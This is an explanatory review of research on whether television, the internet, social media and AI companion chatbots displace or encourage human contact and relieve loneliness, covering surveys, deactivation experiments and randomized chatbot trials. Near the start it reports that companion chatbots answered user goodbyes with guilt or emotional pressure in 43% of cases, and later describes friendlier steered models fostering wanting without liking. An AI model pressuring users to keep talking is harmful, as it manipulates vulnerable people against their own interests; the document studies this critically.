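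A companion that appears to need its user is a clearer cause for concern. The audiences Horton and Wohl described could switch off whenever they liked and owed the performer nothing. Shaqeel cites a Harvard Business School analysis of 1,200 user goodbyes to companions, in which 43% of the replies used guilt or another form of emotional pressure. A user who stays another half hour may be late to meet someone. Studies of television offer almost no guide to how often that happens, because a sitcom character can't respond when a viewer switches off.

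Media figures can bring people together by giving them something to share, as when friends watch a series and argue about the ending. Sunami cites research by Gomillion and colleagues in which couples who shared media tended to have better relationships, though happy couples may watch more together. Conversations with a chatbot are private, so they give people less to share. Some users find each other in online forums about their companions, and a study that counted only time with the chatbot would miss those friendships.

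A company's control over a companion undermines the safety that Murray and colleagues think people are looking for. A viewer who has been hurt can rewatch a favorite episode, and the character will be as kind as before. Replika's users had no such guarantee. A business decision could make a previously affectionate companion turn them down the next day, so those who had gone to it to escape rejection would meet rejection there too.

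## Did earlier technologies displace human contact or stimulate it?

Unlike television, the internet of the 1990s let people write to each other, and most people who went online did. The first results from Robert Kraut and his colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University suggested that the internet isolated people, which the researchers had not expected of such a social technology.

### The Internet Paradox

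*Internet paradox* (Kraut et al., 1998) followed 169 people in 73 households during their first one to two years online. The researchers gave each family a computer and internet access in 1995 or 1996, recorded how much each person used the internet, and surveyed everyone at the start and again in May 1997. The more people used the internet, the more their social circles shrank and the less they talked with their families. Heavier users also became lonelier, more depressed and more stressed.

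The researchers called this a paradox because participants mainly used the internet to communicate. They suggested that people were replacing strong relationships with weak ones, for example by spending the evening writing to a stranger in a chat room instead of phoning a sister. On this account, displacement can happen even if people communicate as much as before.

According to a student critique on Stanford University's website, the researchers also found that people's wellbeing before they went online did not predict how much they used the internet, but their use did predict a later decline in wellbeing. This counts against the idea that lonely people simply went online more.

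The critique's main objection is that the study had no control group of families without internet access. The participants came from high school journalism programmes and community organisations and started with more social ties than most people. Some of those ties might therefore have lapsed even without internet access, and a control group would have shown how many.

Nobody assigned people their hours online, so the study could not establish why heavier users changed more. A student whose friends moved away after school, for example, might have become lonelier and gone online more as a result. The researchers said the effects were not large.

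### What had changed by 1998

The team surveyed the families again in early 1998, and most of the harm had gone. *Internet Paradox Revisited* (Kraut, Kiesler and colleagues, 2002) reports this follow-up of 208 people, a larger group than before because it included anyone who had completed two of the three surveys. According to *Internet Evolution and Social Impact* (Kiesler, Kraut and colleagues, 2001), heavier use went with more depressive symptoms in the first 12 to 18 months but with fewer after that, and the link with loneliness disappeared. Only stress kept rising with use, and the team guessed that this was because people had more electronic communication to deal with (Carnegie Mellon News, 2001).

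One explanation is that people learned to use the internet better, and another is that more of their friends had come online. The number of Americans with internet access at home more than quadrupled between 1995 and 1998. Someone who went online in 1995 could reach thousands of strangers but perhaps not her best friend, while by 1998 she could probably reach both. Kiesler and colleagues lean towards the second explanation, though they acknowledge that a follow-up of the same people cannot separate the two. The original effects were also small enough that some may have been due to chance.

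The researchers then studied 406 people (446 in the earlier chapter) who had just bought a computer or a television. To run a proper experiment this time, they offered free internet service to half of the households with new computers and paid the other half $225 to take part without it. Within six months, 84% of the second group had got internet access on their own, and 94% of the first group had access, so the researchers had to abandon the comparison. A long trial of AI companions could fail in the same way, because people in the control group can download one for free.

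Without the experiment, the team could only compare heavier and lighter internet users. Heavier users' social circles grew more, and they saw slightly more of their friends and family face to face. Users one standard deviation higher in internet use had 0.09 standard deviations more face-to-face contact. As households came online, watching television was the only home activity that declined overall.

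These results are encouraging, but they do not show that the internet caused the extra contact. The researchers measured internet use and contact over the same period, so someone who joined a choir might have both seen more people and sent more emails because of it. Participants also estimated their own use, and where the team could compare these estimates with the number of logins, the correlation was only 0.42 to 0.55.

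### Where does an hour online come from?

Norman Nie, a political scientist at Stanford, had a simpler argument for displacement. A day has 24 hours, so people who start spending an hour online must spend an hour less on something else.

In *Internet and Society*, Nie and Erbring (2000) surveyed 4,113 American adults and asked those who used the internet what had changed. Among people online for more than 10 hours a week, 65% said they watched less television, 27% said they talked less on the phone, and 15% said they spent less time with family and friends. Nie and Erbring note that those who talked less on the phone may have switched to email, or the internet connection may have tied up the household's only phone line. These results support a milder claim than Nie's announcement that the more people used the internet, "the less time they spend with real human beings".

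In June 2004, Nie's institute surveyed another 4,839 Americans and put numbers on the exchange. According to The New York Times' *Internet Use Said to Cut Into TV Viewing and Socializing*, each hour online went with 23.5 fewer minutes of face-to-face contact, 10 fewer minutes of television and 8.5 fewer minutes of sleep. The time budget for that hour is:

$$\Delta P + \Delta V + \Delta S + \Delta O = -60$$

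Here *P* is time with people, *V* is television, *S* is sleep and *O* is everything else, all in minutes, and Δ is the change in each. If the activities do not overlap, the three reported figures account for 42 minutes of each hour online, and the other 18 minutes come from everything else. Each minute online would then reduce time with people by about 0.39 minutes.

The equation has to balance, but that doesn't determine which term changes. Someone who gives up an hour of television or sleep to go online loses no time with people. Researchers therefore have to measure Δ*P*. The 23.5-minute figure came from comparing different people, so it may partly reflect who goes online most, such as people who live alone.

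ClickZ's *Internet Edges Out Family Time More Than TV Time* treats 23.5 fewer minutes with family per hour online as a loss that each user suffered. The average user in the survey was online for three hours a day, so the article concludes that users spend 70 minutes less a day with their families.

The equation also assumes that people do one thing at a time. When a couple talk on the sofa while one of them reads email, that time is spent both online and together.

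*Internet Use, Interpersonal Relations, and Sociability* (Nie, Hillygus and Erbring, 2002) used better data, from time diaries. Internet use at home was associated with much less time with friends and family. Use at work was associated with less time with colleagues, but with little difference in time with friends and family. Displacement would produce this pattern, because time online can only replace time with people who are around at that moment. But people may also go online at home because nobody else is there.

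Jonathan Gershuny, a British sociologist, replied that researchers needed diaries from the same people before and after they started using the web. His *Web-use and Net-nerds* (2002) analysed such diaries from a national sample in Britain between 1999 and 2001, and the negative effect on social life disappeared. People who started using the web spent more time at the cinema, in restaurants and on other leisure outside the home. He cautions that any effects at this early stage were very small.

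He also offers a way to predict what a technology will displace, which the time budget cannot do. A new technology tends to replace older activities that serve the same purpose. In the 1950s, people who bought televisions went to the cinema less because television also gave them films to watch. A technology can also make an activity so much easier or better that people do more of it. By this reasoning, email could replace phone calls between friends and still lead them to meet more often by making evenings out easier to arrange.

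### Talking to friends and talking to strangers

By the middle of the 2000s, teenagers were using the internet mainly to talk to each other. In *Online Communication and Adolescent Well-Being*, Valkenburg and Peter (2007) used this to test the displacement hypothesis against the stimulation hypothesis. They pointed out that under both hypotheses, time with friends improves friendships, and better friendships make teenagers happier. The hypotheses differ only on whether online communication reduces or increases time with friends.

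Valkenburg and Peter surveyed 1,210 Dutch internet users aged 10 to 17 in December 2005. They asked separately about instant messaging and public chatrooms. Of the respondents, 91% often or always used instant messaging to talk to existing friends, and 37% often or always used chatrooms for this. To measure time with friends, they asked how often respondents met friends they knew offline, went places with them and had fun with them.

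| Link | Standardised estimate |
|---|---|
| Messaging and time with friends | 0.15 |
| Public chat and time with friends | 0.02 (not significant) |
| Time with friends and quality of friendships | 0.30 |
| Quality of friendships and wellbeing | 0.16 |

Teenagers who messaged more saw their friends more, as the stimulation hypothesis predicts, but the difference was modest. Messaging for three more hours a day was associated with a score about a quarter of a point higher on a nine-point scale of time with friends.

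The gain in wellbeing was much smaller still. Multiplying the three links from messaging to wellbeing gives 0.15 × 0.30 × 0.16, or about 0.007. Time with friends was also directly linked to wellbeing (0.13), which adds another 0.02. Two teenagers whose messaging differed by one standard deviation, about 21 hours a week, would therefore differ by less than 0.03 standard deviations in wellbeing. The simple correlation between messaging and wellbeing was −0.03, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The survey supports a link between messaging and seeing friends, but provides almost no evidence that messaging made teenagers happier.

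It also cannot show that messaging came first, because a boy who sees his friends every afternoon has more to message them about in the evening. Valkenburg and Peter acknowledge this and call for studies that follow teenagers over time.

Teenagers who spent more time in public chatrooms saw their friends neither less nor more often, so the survey did not show displacement or stimulation. Average use was only 12 minutes a day, which made the survey a poor test of what heavy use would do.

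Valkenburg and Peter surveyed 816 adolescents for *Internet Communication and Its Relation to Well-Being* (2007) and first found that those who communicated more online had lower wellbeing. This direct link disappeared once they accounted for how close the adolescents were to their friends and how much they talked with strangers online. A measure that combined conversations with friends and strangers would have given a misleading result.

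Conversations with strangers can still make people feel better. *In Defense of the Internet* (Shaw and Gant, 2002) found that participants were less lonely and depressed after five online chats with an anonymous partner. The study does not show whether they went on to see other people more often.

Valkenburg and Peter reviewed the field again in *Social Consequences of the Internet for Adolescents* (2009). Several studies in the 1990s had found internet use harmful, but newer ones tended to find the opposite.

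### Do the rich get richer?

An average effect near zero can hide gains for some people and losses for others. In the 1998–99 study, extraverts who used the internet more became less lonely and gained self-esteem, while introverts who used it more became lonelier and lost self-esteem. The researchers called this "the rich get richer" because people who already have friends and social skills benefit most.

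The competing idea is social compensation, which predicts that people with few friends benefit most from going online because they have the most to gain. A shy teenager might find others online who share an interest that nobody at school has. People who already have good relationships could even end up worse off. Kiesler and colleagues cite research on support groups for cancer patients, in which some patients with supportive spouses did worse after joining a group.

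Social compensation is a stronger claim than the compensation account of why people start using a technology. In that account, unmet needs lead to use, but a lonely person can turn to the internet for company without finding any. Something like this may have happened in the 1998–99 study. People with less social support were slightly more likely to visit chatrooms and look for new people online (support and this kind of use correlated at −0.11), but internet use did not help them more than it helped everyone else.

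The difference between extraverts and introverts, defined here as people one standard deviation above and below average extraversion, was small. If the internet had no effect on the loneliness of someone of average extraversion, the estimate implies that a one-standard-deviation rise in use would reduce an extravert's loneliness by 0.08 standard deviations and increase an introvert's by the same amount. The results changed little when the researchers accounted for the kind of internet use.

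More recent evidence on social media shows a similar pattern. *Doomscrolling or connecting*, published by About Manchester, describes a review by the psychologist Rebecca Nowland in which people with strong offline networks benefited more from social media. Passive use, such as scrolling without interacting, was associated with more loneliness.

### A way station or an escape

*Loneliness and Social Internet Use* (Nowland, Necka and Cacioppo, 2018) argues that the internet reduces loneliness when people use it as a "way station" to forming new relationships or improving existing ones, and increases loneliness when they use it to escape the social world and the pain of dealing with others.

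Suppose two men who have just moved to a new city each join an online group for cyclists. One asks about local rides and goes on one that Sunday. The other spends his Sundays in the online group because nobody there will see how nervous he is. Their logged time online might be the same.

*Loneliness and Social Internet Use* also presents loneliness as a cause of the less helpful kind of use. Lonely people tend to prefer socialising online, and they are more likely to do it in ways that take time from offline activities. This would produce a cycle in which the people who most need to use the internet to build relationships are the most likely to use it to withdraw from others. Similarly, among gamers in Hong Kong, playing to escape problems was linked to social withdrawal.

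The theory fits the results about extraverts and introverts, but it is hard to test. If researchers decide that someone was escaping only after seeing that he became lonelier, no result could disprove the theory. They would first have to ask people why they go online, or record whether they try to arrange meetings, and then see who becomes less lonely. In slides from February 2022, Nowland still listed the lack of long-term studies as a research gap.

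One long-term study suggests that using the internet socially may make people less lonely even if it doesn't widen their social circle. *The relationships between social internet use, social contact, and loneliness* covers 1,923 Dutch adults aged 55 and over in four surveys between 2011 and 2022. The researchers used random intercepts, which separate a person's usual level from temporary changes. When people used the internet socially more than usual, they were slightly less lonely at the next survey (−0.07). But they were not in frequent contact with more people, so a wider circle does not explain the improvement.

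They may have had better conversations with the same people, which a count of contacts would miss. Surveys three or four years apart could also miss short-lived changes. Less loneliness was not a sign of more human contact in these surveys.

### Did social media take time from friends?

People now spend less time together face to face than they did in the 1990s. *Social media use, social displacement, and well-being* (Hall and Liu, 2022) reviewed the research and found very little direct or causal evidence that social media is responsible. The review concluded that social media most likely displaces other media.

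Jeffrey Hall plotted official time-use surveys from the United States, Britain and Australia between 1995 and 2021. He found that face-to-face time fell at a similar rate in all three countries, and that the decline began well before social media (University of Kansas, *In-person socialization down, but social media isn't to blame, researcher says*, 2022). Hall thinks social media mainly takes time from television, and also from work and chores, while long working hours and commutes leave less time for friends. When people saved commuting time during the pandemic, they did not spend it socialising, but restrictions on meeting in 2020 and 2021 make that a poor test.

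The decline began too early for social media to have started it, but social media could still have contributed later. If television was keeping people at home in 1995 and phones were doing so in 2015, the decline could have continued at the same rate.

A technology can also displace contact across a whole group, which comparisons between individuals would miss. *Does technology make us lonely?* (Folgner, 2026) mentions a study of 8.2 million young Americans by Jean Twenge and colleagues. They found that young people as a group saw their friends less in person as social media spread, but that the individuals who used social media more also saw their friends more. Both can be true if social media changes what everyone does. If the rest of a class spends Friday night on their phones, the one pupil without a phone has nobody to go out with. This pattern is compatible with displacement but does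 not establish it, because many other things changed over the same years.

### Paying people to leave Facebook

Deactivation experiments provide the strongest evidence on individuals, because researchers choose at random who gives up the technology. The best known is *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), by the economist Hunt Allcott and colleagues. They recruited 2,743 Facebook users before the 2018 US elections and asked how much money they would want to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. They then randomly chose some of the 61% who would accept less than $102 and paid them to deactivate.

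Leaving Facebook freed about 60 minutes a day. People also used other social media less, and reported watching more television alone and spending more time with friends and family. Facebook had therefore displaced some time with other people, contrary to the view that social media displaces only other media. It had also displaced some solitary television, so only part of the freed time went to social contact.

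Leaving Facebook improved wellbeing by 0.09 standard deviations, which is a small effect. If we picked one person at random from those who left and one from those who stayed, the one who left would have the higher wellbeing score about 52 or 53 times in 100, versus 50 if leaving had no effect.

*The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (2025) reports two larger experiments that Allcott and another team ran before the 2020 election, with about 20,000 Facebook users and 16,000 Instagram users. Some participants deactivated their accounts for six weeks and the others for only the first week. Compared with the one-week break, the six-week break improved an index of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.060 standard deviations for Facebook and 0.041 for Instagram. The Facebook effect came mainly from people over 35 and the Instagram effect mainly from women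 under 25, though the researchers regard these subgroup results as exploratory.

These effects are smaller than the one from 2018. Both studies took place just before American elections, when people's feeds may have been unusually unpleasant. The second also ran during the pandemic, when people had fewer ways to spend free time with others. In any case, an improvement in mood would not show that people had seen more of their friends.

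The design is also limited because each participant left Facebook while most of their friends stayed, so some may have missed invitations sent there. An experiment on individuals cannot show what would happen if a whole group of friends left together. This limit matters less for AI companions, since giving one up does not cut a user off from other people. Researchers have already adapted the design to AI.

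### Fewer spoken words

Valeria Pfeifer and Matthias Mehl found by accident that people were talking less. Pfeifer was checking an older study of whether men or women talk more, and her estimate of how much people spoke was so low that she assumed she had made a mistake. The Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips* reports that they then combined 22 studies in which more than 2,000 people aged 10 to 94 had carried a recorder that switched on at random for short periods. From these samples, they estimated that the number of words people spoke per day fell by an average of 338 each year between 2005 and 2019.

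The number of words people spoke per day fell by 338 each year, or about two minutes of talk. Over 14 years, that adds up to about 4,700 fewer words a day, or half an hour of speech at an ordinary pace. Pfeifer puts the total fall at 28%, which implies that people went from roughly 17,000 words a day to 12,000.

The recordings do not depend on people remembering how much they talked, but they do not show why talking declined. Pfeifer suspects that technology caused much of the decline, because people send messages instead of calling or talking at the office. Other changes between 2005 and 2019 could have reduced talking too. The studies also recruited different people in different years. If the later studies included more people who live alone, the average would fall even if nobody had become quieter.

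The trend also does not show how much human contact people lost. If two sisters stop phoning each other and exchange messages all day, they speak fewer words but are still in touch. Pfeifer argues that typed conversations build less trust than spoken ones, which may well be true, but the recorders did not capture what people typed. The data end before current chatbots became available, so AI companions cannot have caused this decline, which was already under way when they arrived.

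### When no other human is on the line

The internet seems to have increased contact mainly when people used it to reach friends who were also online, and when they already had the confidence to meet them. It was more likely to reduce contact when it served the same purpose as time with others, or when people used it to avoid others. None of these conditions has strong experimental support, but they explain the conflicting results better than a single answer for every technology would.

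| Condition in the earlier research | Likely result | Does it apply to an AI companion? |
|---|---|---|
| More of the user's friends join | Stimulation | No, because the user still talks to the chatbot |
| Messages go to existing friends | Stimulation | No, unless the user then contacts a friend |
| The user has friends and social skills | Greater benefit | Possibly, since the user has people to go back to |
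| The user wants to reconnect | Less loneliness | Yes, if the conversation leads to a person |
| The user wants to escape from people | More loneliness | Yes, and the chatbot can keep the user company indefinitely |
| The technology serves the same purpose as seeing people | Displacement | Yes, when the user wants someone to talk to |
| The time comes from television or sleep | Little loss of contact | Yes |

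The best evidence that earlier technologies stimulated human contact depends on the first two conditions. When a Dutch teenager sent a message in 2005, a friend read it and might reply with a plan for Saturday. Once many of the Pittsburgh families' friends were online, the families could reach them there. An AI companion could become just as popular without putting its users in touch with anyone. It can help a user decide what to say to a friend, but the user still has to contact the friend.

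Using a chatbot takes time regardless of who else is online, so the conditions for displacement do not depend on another person. By Gershuny's reasoning, a conversation with a friend is one of the first things a chatbot might replace, because a chatbot can also reply. A user with no friend to call that evening has no such conversation to lose, and one who would otherwise have watched television may lose no human contact either.

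## Do AI companions relieve loneliness in experiments?

Someone who would otherwise have spent the evening alone loses no human contact by talking to a chatbot, but doesn't necessarily feel less lonely. Researchers have tested whether chatbots reduce loneliness in randomised trials, most lasting between 15 minutes and a month. The longer trials had less encouraging results.

Momentary relief is a drop in loneliness between the start and end of a conversation, while lasting change means the person is still less lonely the next day or month, before opening the app again.

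### Fifteen minutes with a chatbot

For *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues recruited 601 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people to do small tasks. Participants spent 15 minutes chatting with a friendly AI called Jessie, texting another participant, using YouTube, or sitting alone without a device. Another group chatted with Jessie after the researchers told them Jessie was a person. Everyone rated their loneliness before and after on a 100-point scale.

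| Activity | People analysed | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 54 | 33.5 | 26.8 | −6.8 |
| Chatbot they believed was a person | 32 | 42.7 | 32.8 | −9.9 |
| Another participant | 46 | 38.4 | 31.3 | −7.1 |
| YouTube | 37 | 31.9 | 28.8 | −3.1 |
| Nothing | 58 | 41.2 | 46.1 | +4.9 |

De Freitas and colleagues conclude that the chatbot relieved loneliness about as well as a person did, and better than YouTube. It clearly did better than sitting alone, by nearly 12 points. The comparisons with a person and with YouTube are much less certain, because the reported tests compare each group with its own starting score, not with the other groups.

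A rough calculation from the test statistics puts the chatbot's advantage over YouTube at 3.7 points, with a margin of error of about 4.7, so it could be chance. The chatbot and the human partner differed by only 0.4 points, but the margin of error is about 6.6, almost as large as the relief itself. The experiment was therefore too small to show that they relieve loneliness equally well.

The human partner was also a stranger doing a paid task, which is a low standard for human company. Participants got a human partner only if another participant turned up within a minute, so assignment to that group was not fully random. The table excludes about half of the original participants, who failed a confusing check question, but the results were similar when the researchers included them.

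### Why might a chatbot help?

In a larger experiment with 1,381 people, De Freitas and colleagues compared three chatbots that used the same language model, GPT-4, with different instructions. The first, Jessie, was warm and caring. The second was a formal assistant that helped with any topic but offered no emotional responses, and the third would only help with grammar, unit conversion and basic arithmetic. After 15 minutes, loneliness fell by 8.7 points with Jessie and by 2.1 with the assistant, and hardly changed with the third chatbot.

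The researchers attribute Jessie's advantage to people feeling heard, which means feeling that someone received what they said with attention, empathy and respect. Participants rated statements such as "The chatbot put itself in my shoes". On this measure, Jessie scored 71 out of 100, the assistant 25 and the limited chatbot 12. In a statistical analysis, feeling heard accounted for more than twice as much of Jessie's advantage over the assistant as did participants' ratings of how well the chatbot held a conversation.

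The researchers varied how caring the chatbot's manner was, so the experiment is good evidence that a caring manner matters. It is weaker evidence that feeling heard is the reason, because participants rated both feeling heard and loneliness after the chat, and someone who has just cheered up may credit the chatbot with understanding them. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026), the version in the *Journal of Consumer Research*, adds that distraction and talking about oneself do not explain the benefit on their own.

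### A week of daily conversations

Suppose a man's loneliness falls from 40 to 33 every evening when he talks to a chatbot, and is back at 40 by the next evening. He gets seven points of relief a day, but after a week he is as lonely as he was at the start. To separate the two effects, let *B* be a person's loneliness just before the day's conversation, *A* their loneliness just after it, and *C* the loneliness of a control group without a chatbot. The small numbers are days:

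$$\text{momentary relief on day } d = B_d - A_d$$

$$\text{lasting change over a week} = (B_1 - B_7) - (C_1 - C_7)$$

The second line subtracts the change in the control group because loneliness scores can fall during a study for reasons unrelated to the chatbot.

De Freitas and colleagues collected the data for both calculations in April 2024. They asked one group to talk to the chatbot Jessie for 15 minutes a day for a week and to rate their loneliness before and after each conversation. A control group only rated their loneliness once a day. The analysis covers the 314 chatbot users and 362 controls who completed all seven days.

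Momentary loneliness fell from 36.6 to 30.7 in an average session, or about 0.2 standard deviations. The drop was largest on the first day, then smaller but roughly steady for the rest of the week.

The study found no sign of a lasting change. Loneliness fell by about 0.9 points a day in the chatbot group and by about 1.4 points a day in the control group. Chatbot users' loneliness scores before their sessions averaged 36.6 over the week. The controls averaged 37.1, 35.0 and 33.1 on days two, three and five, so the relief does not seem to have carried over to the next day. The researchers suggest that daily check-ins may have felt caring to both groups. People may also give milder answers when they see the same questions every day.

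The 2024 abstract states that an AI companion "consistently reduces loneliness over the course of a week", which is easy to read as a cumulative effect. The 2026 abstract describes the data better, reporting "momentary reductions in loneliness after use". Fifteen minutes of use lowers the loneliness score by about a sixth, and even momentary relief is worth something to a person who dreads the evenings.

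### Two weeks with a chatbot or a classmate

The next trial, described in *A random human peer is better than a highly supportive chatbot* (Li, 2025), directly measured lasting change in loneliness among 296 first-semester students at a Canadian university. The preregistered study appeared in the *Journal of Experimental Social Psychology* in 2026. For two weeks, students texted a randomly chosen fellow student, texted an AI friend called Sam, or wrote one sentence a day about their day. They filled in a loneliness questionnaire before the study and again on day 15.

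Only the students who texted another student became less lonely. Talking to Sam reduced loneliness no more than writing the sentence did, according to the University of British Columbia's news release *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*. Sam did improve students' mood, with negative feelings lower after a chat than after journaling. In *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness*, Petrova (2026) reports a similar benefit in the group that texted a person.

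Sam's results suggest that feeling heard is not enough to relieve loneliness. The researchers had instructed Sam to listen, validate feelings and check in, and its messages expressed more empathy than those of the human partners. The students, however, expressed much less empathy towards Sam than towards each other. Li suggests that people also need to give support to feel that they matter. The messages are consistent with this hypothesis, but the trial did not test it because it did not vary whether students could give support.

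A fellow student can also offer more than texts, such as an invitation to a study group. A third of the students in the human group exchanged contact details, so some may have made a friend.

Petrova and Metko report that the student pairs met briefly in person before they started texting. The trial therefore compared the chatbot Sam with a combination of a short meeting, two weeks of texts and the prospect of running into the other student on campus. It can't show that human texts alone relieve loneliness better than AI texts. To test that, researchers could pair strangers who never meet, or give the chatbot group the same brief meeting with a student they don't text afterwards.

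Neither the Sam group nor the journal group had the meeting, so it does not affect the comparison between them. That comparison matters more for AI companions, and Sam did no better than writing one sentence a day. The main doubt is whether Sam had a small lasting benefit that the trial missed, because with about 99 students in each group it could reliably detect only differences of around 0.4 standard deviations or more.

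### Three to four weeks

In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) assigned 183 people, recruited through Prolific, to spend at least 10 minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika, a commercial companion app, or playing word games such as Wordle.

The 155 people who finished did the task on an average of 6.6 days a week, so low chatbot use does not explain the result.

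The two groups did not differ in loneliness, satisfaction with their social lives, or how much they thought the task had affected their relationships. With fewer than 80 people in each group, this result rules out a large effect in either direction but not a small one.

One difference did appear on days 7 and 14, when Replika users agreed more strongly that they wanted company, support or someone to talk to "right now" (1.95 against 1.46 on a five-point scale on day 7). It had gone by day 21. Guingrich and Graziano describe this as a greater desire to connect with other people, which would be encouraging, but the questions do not mention other people, so a user who wanted to get back to Replika could have given the same answers.

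People who saw Replika as more humanlike thought it had helped their relationships more. Their scores on the separate social health questionnaire did not show a matching change, so the reported benefit may reflect what they believed about the chatbot more than what it did. Replika was also easy to give up. Four weeks after the trial, 22% of those who answered a follow-up survey said they had kept using it, compared with 62% for the word games.

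Fang and colleagues ran a larger trial in 2025, with 981 people who talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. As Guingrich and Graziano describe it, the researchers randomly assigned people to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. The trial produced three kinds of result, and only one of them is a randomised comparison:

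| Result | What the researchers compared | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| No significant differences between voices or topics | Randomly assigned groups | Whether the type of conversation matters |
| Slightly less loneliness and less socialising after four weeks | The same people at the start and end | Little, because nobody went without a chatbot |
| More loneliness, dependence and problem use among people who talked longer | People who chose to talk for different amounts of time | An association, which could run either way |

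News reports that heavy use is harmful rely on the last row of the table. Participants chose whether to talk for longer, and those having a lonely month might well have done so. The associations were also tiny, at no more than about 0.06. The fall in loneliness is no stronger evidence of a benefit, because loneliness also fell in De Freitas's control group.

The largest trial did include a control group that carried on as usual. Fréget, Reshef and Senik, in *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, asked French adults to have at least one personal conversation a day for 28 days with an AI tool of their choice. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*, reports that the trial had 12,365 participants, about half of them in the control group. The people who talked to AI became lonelier, less satisfied with life and more depressed than the controls. They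 also spent less time with friends and family.

This trial is the strongest evidence that personal conversations with AI can make loneliness worse, but the effect may be small. A trial of this size could detect a difference of about 0.05 standard deviations, which few people would notice in themselves. The control group also had no daily task, so the harm could come from dwelling on personal problems every day rather than from AI itself. Fréget told *Fortune* that some conversations may prolong rumination and leave a person less inclined to go out. A third group that wrote a private diary about the same subjects would help show whether the AI's replies add to the harm.

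### Varying how warm the chatbot is

Companies can change a chatbot's manner more easily than they can change who uses it. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (December 2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues tested how much that manner matters. They call a chatbot relationship-seeking if it jokes, expresses emotion, claims to have had experiences and shows interest in the user as a friend might, and relationship-avoiding if it is formal and impersonal.

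The researchers used an open language model, Llama-3.1-70B. Such a model turns text into long lists of numbers as it processes it. They trained another list of numbers, a steering vector *v*, that makes replies more relationship-seeking when they add it partway through the processing:

$$h' = h + \lambda v$$

Here *h* is the model's usual internal state and *λ* is the dose. The model is friendliest at *λ* = 1, coldest at −1, and behaves normally at 0. A written instruction to be friendly would have been simpler, but users can undo it by asking the chatbot to act more like a tool. In tests, the steered model kept its manner despite such requests.

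The main trial had 2,026 adults who matched the British population on census characteristics. They talked to the model for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks, and 89% finished. Each person got one of five doses (−1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1). The researchers also randomised whether people discussed personal matters or British politics, and whether the model remembered earlier conversations.

The table compares the two positive doses with the two negative ones. The first four outcomes are on 100-point scales, and the last two are in standard deviations.

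| Outcome | Effect of a relationship-seeking model |
|---|---|
| How likeable the model was | +7.4 |
| Feeling connected and understood | +10.3 |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 |
| Wish for AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
| Social health, including loneliness | +0.05 (−0.04 to 0.13) |
| Emotional health | −0.02 (−0.10 to 0.06) |

People liked the friendlier models and became more attached to them. They also felt more understood, by 10 points, but after a month they were no less lonely. Their social health hardly changed, and the estimate is precise enough to rule out all but a small benefit. This is the best evidence against the idea that feeling understood leads to lasting change.

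Attachment and liking peaked at a moderate dose of friendliness, about 0.5, and people found the most effusive version less attractive. After the first conversation, people rated relationship-seeking models 11 points more engaging than the colder ones, but by the twentieth the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Over the same weeks, sadness at the end of conversations increased.

Kirk and colleagues call this a gap between liking and wanting, a pattern known from addiction research. They classified 23.4% of participants as wanting the AI more while liking it less, and estimate that one more person will show the pattern for every 20 who get a relationship-seeking model instead of a colder one. This is a warning sign, but it isn't enough to diagnose addiction. They measured wanting as sadness at parting, which people can feel without having trouble saying goodbye, and it rose mainly in the last week,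 when participants were about to lose access.

Talking about personal matters rather than politics left people with slightly worse emotional health at the end of the month (−0.09 standard deviations). This fits the French result but does not show that personal conversations did harm. In a second trial, 1,506 other people talked to the model only once. Compared with them, people who discussed politics for a month had better emotional health, and people who discussed personal matters had about the same. The researchers did not randomly assign people between the two trials, so this comparison is weaker than those within each trial.

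### Why do the results differ?

The trials disagree less than their headlines suggest, because they compared chatbots with different things.

| Trial | Length | Comparison | Loneliness with the chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Freitas and colleagues | 15 minutes | Sitting alone | Lower straight afterwards |
| De Freitas and colleagues | 1 week | Daily questions only | Lower after each chat, no lasting change |
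| Li | 2 weeks | One sentence a day | No difference |
| Guingrich and Graziano | 3 weeks | Word games | No difference |
| Kirk and colleagues | 4 weeks | A colder chatbot | No difference in social health |
| Fréget and colleagues | 4 weeks | Life as usual | Higher |

A chatbot's advantage is largest when the alternative is 15 minutes of enforced boredom, which made people lonelier. Few people with a phone spend time that way. Word games and a short diary are more realistic alternatives, and chatbots did no better than either. The comparison with life as usual is the most relevant to someone deciding whether to start using a companion, because it includes whatever the conversations replace.

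Timing explains much of the remaining difference between the results. De Freitas's team measured loneliness within minutes of a conversation, while the longer trials mostly measured how people felt in general. A person can feel less lonely right after a conversation without feeling less lonely overall. The two smaller null results are also compatible with the French result. If daily personal conversations raise loneliness by a twentieth of a standard deviation, trials with 100 people in each group would nearly always fail to detect it.

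Short trials probably overstate the benefits of AI companions because the experience is still new to users. In De Freitas's week-long study, relief from loneliness was greatest on the first day, and the friendlier models in Kirk's study became less appealing over time. Guingrich and Graziano describe an older study in which 118 people had seven short chats with a bot called Mitsuku over three weeks and liked it less as time went on. Mitsuku was much cruder than the bots in the newer studies, though, so its limitations may explain some of that decline.

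Participants in all of these trials talked to a chatbot because researchers asked them to, and usually paid them. Someone who chooses to open Replika after a bad phone call may get more out of it than someone completing a daily task. Users outside the trials can also talk for hours, and none of the trials randomly assigned anyone to do that. The results are therefore a fair guide to light, regular use, but provide little evidence about heavy use.

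Companies have also since replaced the models tested, which were a version of GPT-3 in De Freitas's first experiment and GPT-4o in Fang's trial. Newer models hold better conversations and might give more relief. I doubt that this would turn momentary relief into lasting change, since Sam already expressed more empathy than students did, but no trial has tested it. Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models from 2023 to 2025 and found that relationship-seeking rose by nearly a point a year on a 10-point scale. The typical 2025 model had a relationship-seeking dose of about 0.27, not far below the dose at which attachment peaked.

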